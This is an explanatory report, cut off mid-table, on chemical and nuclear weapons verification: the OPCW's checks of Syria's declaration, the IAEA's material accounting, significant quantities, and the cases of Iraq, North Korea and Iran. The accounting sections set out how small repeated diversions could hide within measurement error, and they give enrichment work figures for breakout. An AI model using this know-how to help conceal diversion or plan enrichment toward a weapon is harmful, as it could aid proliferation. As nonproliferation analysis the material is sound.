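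This removed a large arsenal from a government that had probably just used part of it. But inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration did not match the evidence. From 2014 a special OPCW team compared the declaration with documents, interviews and samples. It raised 26 issues and had resolved seven of them by the end of 2024. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or whose fate nobody had verified.

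Under this questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. It added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six previously undeclared chemical warfare agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. The amendments show that persistent checking can force admissions even from a hostile government. They also show how much Syria had left out of its declaration, although inspectors had certified that what it listed was destroyed.

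In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical in a laboratory sample from Barzah, a site of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which ran much of Syria's weapons research. They asked about it again at their inspection in November 2024 and received no new technical information. Because the chemical was on the schedules, inspectors had a specific question to put to the government, but they could not compel an answer and got none in six years.

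In 2016 the Executive Council ordered two inspections a year at Barzah and a second research site. By 2024 inspectors had completed eleven rounds instead of about sixteen. Throughout 2024 Syria also refused to deal with the team identifying those responsible for attacks and kept it away from relevant locations. Inspectors had known almost from the start that the declaration was unreliable, but they could not search the country for what was missing.

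### What inspectors found after Assad fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. The OPCW's then director-general, Fernando Arias, met the new leaders in Damascus two months later, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts.

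In August 2025 inspectors sampled deteriorating buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. Further samples in January 2026 indicated a second agent.

An OPCW team visited a location near Aleppo from 27 to 29 January 2026 to assess large undeclared storage containers for precursors and 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. Over a dozen of the containers had been emptied, and the cylinders were gone. Officials accompanying the inspectors first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day the authorities said that the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW took eight samples from the containers, and in late May it was still waiting for the investigation's relevant findings and for the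 results of samples from the area.

This happened under a government that was cooperating with the inspectors. If its account is correct, nobody stole the cylinders, but the inspectors lost the chance to examine them and verify their destruction as the Convention requires. If the account is wrong, somebody may hold 75 chemical weapons. The OPCW knew about the cylinders before its visit, but it does not guard sites, so a new state with damaged institutions had to keep them safe. In March the OPCW called the diversion of weapons or related material to non-state groups "an acute risk".

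Fighting in the region also disrupted the search. After Assad's fall, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks in Syria. Its foreign minister said this was to keep them from "radicals", according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. OPCW staff had to leave the country on 17 March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and returned once security improved.

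The team made its largest find in May 2026, when it discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets matched those used at Ghouta. This suggests that the Assad government kept some of the weapon types it promised to give up after Ghouta.

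Western governments treated the discovery as proof of deception. Britain's delegate told the UN Security Council that Assad had tried "to actively deceive the international community", and France warned that the find had only begun to reveal the hidden programme. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026) also records Russia's objection that the OPCW had been too quick to assign blame. That objection does not explain why Syria's supposedly complete declaration omitted the munitions.

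In June the new government corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. The foreign minister said the former government had concealed them, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Eighteen suspects, including senior officers, were in custody by October. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions the OPCW had seen Syria destroy since 2014.

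Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing every step the Council demanded, including a full account of its stocks. In November 2025 the parties relaxed that condition to let the Council take progress into account, and the Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026. Keeping the old condition would have punished the new government for weapons that its predecessor had hidden and that it was helping to find.

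The search has continued since. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

The schedules already covered sarin and its main precursors, so they were not to blame for Syria's omissions. The OPCW's checks led inspectors to conclude early on that the declaration was wrong, but did not show them where the missing weapons were. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with undeclared sites. The OPCW's inspectors could search properly only after the government that had hidden the weapons lost power.

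## How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government set up a committee to consider how the world could control nuclear weapons. The committee's advisers rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb and send inspectors to check that states obeyed, because they believed inspectors would fail as long as states owned the mines and plants. They proposed international ownership instead, but their plan failed at the United Nations. The IAEA now does much the same kind of inspection that they thought would not work.

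### The 1946 plan for international ownership

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran a large government-owned power company, led its board of five consultants. The board also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The government published their work, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

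The consultants started from the overlap between peaceful and military nuclear work. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a uranium reactor produces plutonium whatever its purpose. If a treaty banned only the finished weapon, any state could lawfully build the plants, stockpile the material and stop just short of making a bomb.

The consultants thought that inspectors under such a treaty would have to follow material through huge plants that the operators knew far better, and detect losses that were tiny compared with the amounts passing through. Because making plutonium would be lawful, inspectors would also have to judge why a state was making it. The consultants doubted that capable scientists would choose a career policing other people's work. They also expected rival governments to keep building plants in case others cheated, so suspicion would grow even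 if everyone obeyed the treaty.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to take the dangerous work away from states. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do its own weapons research so that it could recognise what a cheat might try. States and firms could get licences for work the consultants considered safe, such as running small research reactors or using radioactive isotopes in medicine. The plan relied on controlling uranium because nobody knew how to start a chain reaction without it.

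Ownership by the Authority would make inspection much simpler. A government with its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules by having it, so inspectors could look for the facility without having to work out a motive. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have plants on their own territory with which to respond.

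The consultants were too hopeful about "denaturing" fuel, which meant mixing in other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. They expected that the Authority could denature some fuel and then let states hold it. This works for uranium, because a state would have to enrich the diluted material again. It works much less well for plutonium, so states would have held more dangerous fuel than the plan assumed.

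President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no state could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls.

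Each side's proposal would have made the other take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and industry to foreigners while only the Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building weapons. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. A milder American offer would probably have failed too, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years later.

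### Evidence that knowledge was not the barrier

The consultants had concentrated on material because they expected knowledge of bombs to spread. An American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested a version of that assumption in its Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons work. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged would probably work.

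The experiment covered only part of what a state needs to know. The physicists were well trained, and when they described a test they wanted to run, weapons experts told them what the result would have been. They did not have to enrich uranium, extract plutonium or build anything. Even so, the experiment suggests that designing a weapon would not hold up a government with a few good physicists for long. Making the material would take much longer, because it requires large plants and years of engineering.

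### From ownership to inspection

After Baruch's plan failed, the United States tried secrecy until 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. The IAEA opened in 1957. Its early safeguards applied to particular supplies, so a state that imported a reactor accepted inspection of that reactor and its fuel. The early rules, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), dealt with reactors and left provisions for other kinds of plant to be written as needed.

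The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, went further. It bans parties without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those parties to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, wherever it came from (IAEA, 2022). The treaty still left mines and plants under national control, and a state may enrich uranium or separate plutonium if it declares the work and lets inspectors check it. A declared plant is therefore not proof of a violation, so inspectors have to do the detailed accounting that the 1946 plan would have largely spared them.

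The model agreement for these inspections sets two goals, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material from peaceful use for a weapon or for an unknown purpose. Inspectors do not guard the material, so they cannot prevent diversion, but they try to make sure that other governments find out about it.

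Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that a state violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it breaks its safeguards agreement, because Article III requires safeguards. Other governments can therefore object when a state hides uranium from its accounts, without first proving that it meant to build a bomb.

### How the accounts work

Safeguards accounting is like a shop's stock control, with the IAEA as auditor. A plant is divided on paper into one or more *material balance areas*, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator records each movement, and the government passes the figures to the IAEA. About once a year the operator stops or slows the plant, cleans out the equipment and measures the nuclear material present. Inspectors check the records, count the containers and measure some of them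 with their own instruments.

At an ordinary power reactor, most of the work is counting. The fuel arrives as sealed assemblies with serial numbers, and the operator moves them whole into the reactor and later into a cooling pond. If the pond should hold 400 assemblies and inspectors find 399, one is missing. Plants that handle powders, gases and liquids are much harder to check. A reprocessing plant, for instance, dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and some of the plutonium sticks to pipes, goes out with the waste or cannot be measured exactly.

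Accountants at such a plant add what arrived to the opening inventory and subtract what left, which gives the amount that should remain. They then subtract the measured closing inventory. The difference is *material unaccounted for*. In symbols,

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

Cochran describes a small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that fuel is plutonium, so roughly 800 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year. The other entries in this example are invented.

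| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory, as measured | 40 |
| Added: plutonium in the fuel received | 800 |
| Removed: product shipped | 790 |
| Removed: plutonium in waste | 4 |
| Closing inventory the plant should have | 46 |
| Closing inventory, as measured | 43 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The 3 kg shortfall of plutonium does not mean that anyone took the material, because each figure in the table is a measurement with some error. Cochran puts the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants at roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material passing through, which would be 4 to 8 kg a year for this plant. A shortfall of 3 kg is therefore normal, and so would be an apparent surplus of 3 kg.

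### Why large plants are harder to check

Random measurement errors largely cancel over many batches, but calibration errors add up. Suppose the plant receives its 800 kg of plutonium in 100 batches of 8 kg, and each measurement is off by about 1 per cent in a random direction. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the error on the total is only about 0.8 kg. If the instrument is also badly calibrated and reads 0.5 per cent high every time, that adds an error of 4 kg by the end of the year. Measuring the outgoing plutonium does not cancel this error, because the plant measures incoming plutonium in liquid and outgoing plutonium as powder, with different instruments.

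At a plant that handles ten times as much, as some commercial ones do, the random error grows only to about 2.5 kg, but the calibration error grows to 40 kg. The amount that concerns inspectors is still 8 kg, which the IAEA uses as the approximate amount of plutonium that could make a bomb. That is 1 per cent of the small plant's yearly flow but only 0.1 per cent of the large plant's.

Inspectors also have to decide how big a shortfall should trigger an investigation. If the typical error at the small plant is 4 kg (one standard deviation), and they accept a false alarm in one out of every 20 years when nothing is missing, they would investigate any shortfall above about 6.6 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger an investigation about 64 per cent of the time. At the large plant, where the typical error is 40 kg, the threshold under the same rule is about 66 kg. The same theft would trigger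 an investigation about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing, so the yearly balance is almost useless for finding a loss of that size.

More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. If the large plant balanced its accounts every month, about 670 kg would pass through between counts and the typical error would fall to about 3.3 kg. Inspectors would then have a reasonable chance of noticing a sudden loss of 8 kg. They would be much less likely to notice a state taking 0.7 kg every month for a year, because a small, repeated loss looks like a badly calibrated instrument. Cochran concludes that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could remove enough material for a bomb in about a month without detection. However, that estimate depends mainly on the accounts, and monitoring inside the plant might still reveal the removal.

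Nuclear material accounting can be slow to reveal even a large loss, as an accident at the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield showed. A pipe broke inside a sealed cell, and liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, 20 times the IAEA's figure for a bomb, collected on the floor for months before staff confirmed the leak in April 2005. Discrepancies in the accounts helped to expose the leak, and the plutonium never left the building, but a thief could have moved stolen plutonium elsewhere in that time.

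### Seals and cameras

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at each visit, so they try to keep track of material they have already measured. They fix a seal to a container or a storeroom door, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they can accept the earlier measurement. Each seal has features that make it hard to replace with a copy. Cameras cover places where material could leave, such as the crane above a spent fuel pond, and record at intervals or when something moves.

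Seals and cameras make the accounts much easier to check, but they only record what happens. A broken seal may mean theft or a forklift accident. If a camera fails or a government removes it, inspectors no longer know that the material stayed in place and have to measure it again. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

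The samples include dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces in enrichment plants. Highly enriched particles would suggest that a plant licensed to make reactor fuel had made highly enriched uranium. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who thought this method had dramatically improved inspectors' chances of detecting such production since 1995. Miller also said that inspectors could not at the time verify a centrifuge plant's enrichment capacity, so an operator could understate it and feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors left. The accounts would still balance, because they would include neither the extra uranium nor the product.

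Inspection equipment is easier to fit before a plant is built. In *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, describes the agency's efforts to get designers to plan for inspection from the start, which spares operators expensive alterations later.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material for which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb (Cochran reproduces the definition). This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further and would lose some in the process.

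The figures set how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect. They allow for losses in manufacturing and are not the same as the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A state has no right to divert smaller amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds, by contrast, determine which factories have to report at all.

*Detection time* is the longest delay the IAEA should allow between a diversion and its discovery. The agency bases it on how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming that the state has already built and tested its secret workshops and that every other part of the weapon is ready. Advisers to the agency proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran gives the estimates and the goals for states where the IAEA has not ruled out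 hidden nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
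| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Together these figures determine the inspection work at each site. A spent fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor contains about 5 kg of plutonium, so two missing assemblies would exceed a significant quantity, and inspectors at such a reactor need to be able to notice that loss within three months. A store of separated plutonium needs a check every month. If the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can allow longer intervals, because the state would first have to build the secret workshops that the IAEA otherwise assumes it already has.

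The significant quantity also determines how many containers inspectors measure. Suppose a store has 300 cans that should each hold 2 kg of plutonium, but the operator may have replaced the contents of some with a harmless substitute. Four cans would hold a significant quantity. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of four substituted cans, inspectors would have to measure about 131 cans chosen at random. For a 50 per cent chance, they would need to measure about 48.

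The IAEA also holds governments to these goals. IAEA (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and said that a check of Iran's stock was therefore overdue.

### Are the quantities too high?

Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high and should be near 1 kg and 3 kg. The council based these figures on its own estimates of what a technically capable state would need for a weapon, including a low-yield one. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that the US Department of Energy also uses a lower figure for plutonium, 4 kg, and attributes the difference to the department and the IAEA making different assumptions about the adversary.

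If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb even if inspectors fully met their goal. Moore accepts that this would arguably be a "hole" in the system and says governments should keep it under review. But he points out that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections by an agency that is chronically short of money, so any change would be politically contentious among its members.

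If the significant quantity were 4 kg, someone could divert that much by altering two of the 300 cans in the store, and inspectors would have to measure about 205 cans to have the same 90 per cent chance of detecting it. At 1 kg, altering one can would be enough, and they would have to measure 270. At a large reprocessing plant, the extra effort might achieve little, because a yearly balance there can barely detect the loss of 8 kg, let alone 1 kg.

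Moore's reply is about the cost of a lower figure and does not show that 8 kg is technically correct. The significant quantity therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for. That is a defensible way to set a planning figure, as long as nobody takes a clean inspection report to mean that less than a bomb's worth of material is missing.

The detection times have a more serious weakness. Cochran thinks the estimate that metal can be made into weapon parts in seven to ten days is realistic, because in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the IAEA aims to discover the loss of that metal within a month. A state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member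 states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

Even a goal of one week would leave little time to respond. Inspectors would have to confirm the loss, the agency's board would have to meet and report to the Security Council, and governments would have to agree on pressure that changed the state's mind. The one-month goal is thus too long to detect bomb-making before it is finished, and even a month is too little time for diplomacy. For low-enriched uranium, the accounts can give useful warning because a state still has months of work ahead, close to what analysts now call breakout time. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, warning depends mostly on states not holding the material, which was the consultants' position in 1946.

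### What is under safeguards

The IAEA's latest annual results cover 2025. That year it applied safeguards in 190 states and made almost 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, and in July Madden put the total at 192 states.

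The amount of material is harder to state for the same year. An older IAEA summary, from when 183 states had agreements in force, gave a total of 212,814 significant quantities, most of it plutonium in spent fuel. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, said in the agency's results for 2024 that the amount was still rising. Inspectors are therefore trying to detect the loss of one significant quantity out of more than 200,000, although the material is divided among many sites and most of it is in heavy, highly radioactive assemblies that are hard to move unseen.

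The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength from state to state.

| Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; checks for undeclared material continue | 63 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol in force | 32 |
| No conclusion possible, because of outdated terms for states with little nuclear material | 11 |

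The 75 states and the 63 states have all accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. For the other 32, the accounts support a conclusion only about material that the government has declared. Iran is in none of these groups. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

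The 11 states use the original 1974 version of a simplified agreement, which suspends their duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state has to accept the change itself. Three other parties to the treaty had not brought the required safeguards agreement into force by the end of 2025.

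### The material outside the system

The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) do not have to accept safeguards, because the treaty does not bar them from using their own material in bombs. Each has volunteered some facilities for inspection. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA concluded only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular facilities and items.

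Most of the material that could go directly into a bomb belongs to these countries. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. By the panel's figures, the IAEA or Euratom, the European nuclear agency, safeguarded about 8 tonnes of the uranium and 150 tonnes of the plutonium, roughly 9 per cent of the combined total.

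Plutonium declared as civilian is not always inspected. States had declared about 379 tonnes of it by the end of 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), but only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards. The rest was covered by promises not to use it for military purposes, which can lapse. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement under which it had set aside 25 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. France has said it will reuse material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.

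Countries without nuclear weapons can also take some material out of safeguards. The treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives but allows other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Their safeguards agreements let them withdraw fuel for these uses under arrangements with the IAEA. The agency is still discussing those arrangements with states that plan nuclear-powered navies. Inspectors would have to account for fuel at sea, in vessels whose movements and reactor designs are military secrets.

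## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: undeclared sites and enriched stocks

Iraq, North Korea and Iran each posed a different problem for the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme using uranium it never declared. North Korea declared less plutonium than it had separated, and inspectors detected the discrepancy. Iran declared a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapon grade, and inspectors measured it regularly until Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025.

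### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Its main declared site was the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where inspectors checked the research reactor fuel about twice a year. The fuel contained roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all of it in place.

The standard safeguards agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared buildings. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists worked on ways to enrich uranium and separated a few grams of plutonium. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq built a plant that enriched uranium with large electromagnets. The magnets bend the path of a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used this method for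 the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient. Another Iraqi group worked on gas centrifuges with help from German engineers. Iraq declared none of this uranium, so its declared accounts balanced.

Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made nuclear disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and gave the IAEA the right to look anywhere. In June, guided by American intelligence, inspectors tried to enter a military site near Falluja. Iraqi guards kept them out and fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving by another gate with parts of the magnets. Iraq admitted its enrichment work in July. In September a team found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

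The inspectors also learned that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a rushed effort to dissolve the declared fuel, recover the uranium and make one bomb. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. Because inspectors came only about every six months, Iraq might have made a lot of progress before anyone noticed that the fuel was missing.

The accounts therefore gave no warning of Iraq's main programme. They may have delayed it, because a government that could not take its reactor fuel unnoticed had to spend years building plants to make its own material. Even this is uncertain, because Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, and some historians argue that the attack led Saddam Hussein to put far more money and people into secret enrichment. The programme ended with Iraq's military defeat.

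### What the Additional Protocol opened up

The IAEA made some changes without a new agreement. In February 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections at undeclared sites. It also required states to send design information for a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The old rule, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), required this "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived, so a government could build almost a whole enrichment plant before telling the agency.

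The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model text that the board approved in 1997 and that each state can choose whether to accept. A state that accepts it must report on parts of its nuclear industry that do not appear in the accounts because they contain no nuclear material, including enrichment research, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. The state must also report its uranium mines and describe every building on its nuclear sites.

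For example, suppose a workshop has made parts for 6,000 centrifuges and the declared plants contain 4,000. Even if the uranium accounts balanced, inspectors would want to know where the other 2,000 were.

*Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on safeguards, divides the places that the protocol opens to inspectors into four groups. The protocol sets different terms for each.

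| Place | What the state must allow |
|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site, including closed plants | Access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there |
| Places with nuclear material outside ordinary safeguards, such as mines and some waste stores | Access at 24 hours' notice |
| Places with nuclear work but no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops | Access when the agency has a question about the state's reports, or another way of answering it |
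| Any other place the agency names | Environmental sampling there, or nearby if the state cannot give access |

With these rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the building next to the reactor at two hours' notice. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because the protocol does not let inspectors search a whole country. The agency would first have needed a reason to request access to the site, probably from satellite images or another government's intelligence. The state may also restrict what inspectors see to protect military or commercial secrets.

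### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital. That is about 1 per cent of the 8 kg significant quantity.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from equipment in the reprocessing plant. Laboratories could work out from these when North Korea had separated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips the americium out, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone separated it. Americium itself decays so slowly that the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after *t* years is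 very nearly

2^(*t* / 14.3) − 1.

If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in early 1990, every sample taken in mid-1992 should have had a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 12 per cent. The ratio would have been about 16 per cent for plutonium separated in 1989 and about 5 per cent for plutonium separated in 1991. The laboratories found several different ages, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented as its product.

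The inspectors could conclude that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies later estimated that North Korea could have had enough for one or two bombs. Waste from the earlier reprocessing would have helped settle the question, and satellite photographs suggested that the country was hiding some of this waste at two undeclared sites near Yongbyon.

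In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both places. This was a rare case of an inspectorate using its strongest power, and the chemical treaty's equivalent went unused through 2024. North Korea refused, saying the places were military sites. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

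The IAEA's board reported the breach to the Security Council in April. In May the Council adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China, which had a veto, abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

The dispute became more dangerous in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors wanted to record each rod's position in the core, which would have shown whether the rods were the original fuel or replacements for an earlier load. North Korea refused, and that evidence was lost. The rods held enough plutonium for several more bombs, and the US government considered air strikes.

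In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with cameras and seals for eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

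Inspections in North Korea succeeded as an early warning. Inspectors found a false declaration within months of their first visit, about 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, and the missing plutonium may have been less than one bomb's worth. The warning did not stop the program by itself. The 1994 agreement delayed it, relying on inspectors to show that the declared plants were idle, but did not cover any work North Korea was doing with uranium elsewhere.

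### Breakout time

Iran's case is different because it had declared its most worrying material. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Neither the treaty nor the standard safeguards agreement limits enrichment. A state may enrich uranium to 60 per cent if it declares the material, lets inspectors check it and does not use it for a weapon. Western governments said Iran had no credible civilian use for such uranium. But when the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, it cited undeclared material and activities at undeclared places, not the level of enrichment.

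Analysts measure the danger of a declared stock by its *breakout time*. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* defines this as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Breakout time does not include making the material into metal parts, building the rest of the weapon or fitting it to a missile, and it does not show whether the government has decided to build a bomb.

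Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state has and how far it has already enriched its uranium. Engineers measure enrichment work in *separative work units*, or SWU. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares an enrichment plant to a pump, which can move a lot of water a little way uphill or a little water much further. A plant can likewise enrich a lot of uranium slightly for a reactor or a small amount much more for a bomb.

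The calculation follows the uranium through the plant. A plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and splits it into *P* kilograms of product, which has more uranium-235, and *T* kilograms of leftovers, called tails, which have less. If *f*, *p* and *t* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work is

SWU = *P* × V(*p*) + *T* × V(*t*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

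Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from uranium at 60 per cent takes about 4.5 separative work units (SWU), with tails at 0.3 per cent. The plant needs 1.5 kg of feed and leaves 0.5 kg of tails, so the calculation is 1.76 for the product plus 2.90 for the tails minus 0.12 for the feed. Starting from natural uranium, the same kilogram takes about 193 SWU.

The table applies the formula to each level of enrichment. The last column assumes a small plant described by Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes. With a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, the plant would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court.

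| Starting uranium | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done | Time to make 25 kg at 90% in the small plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
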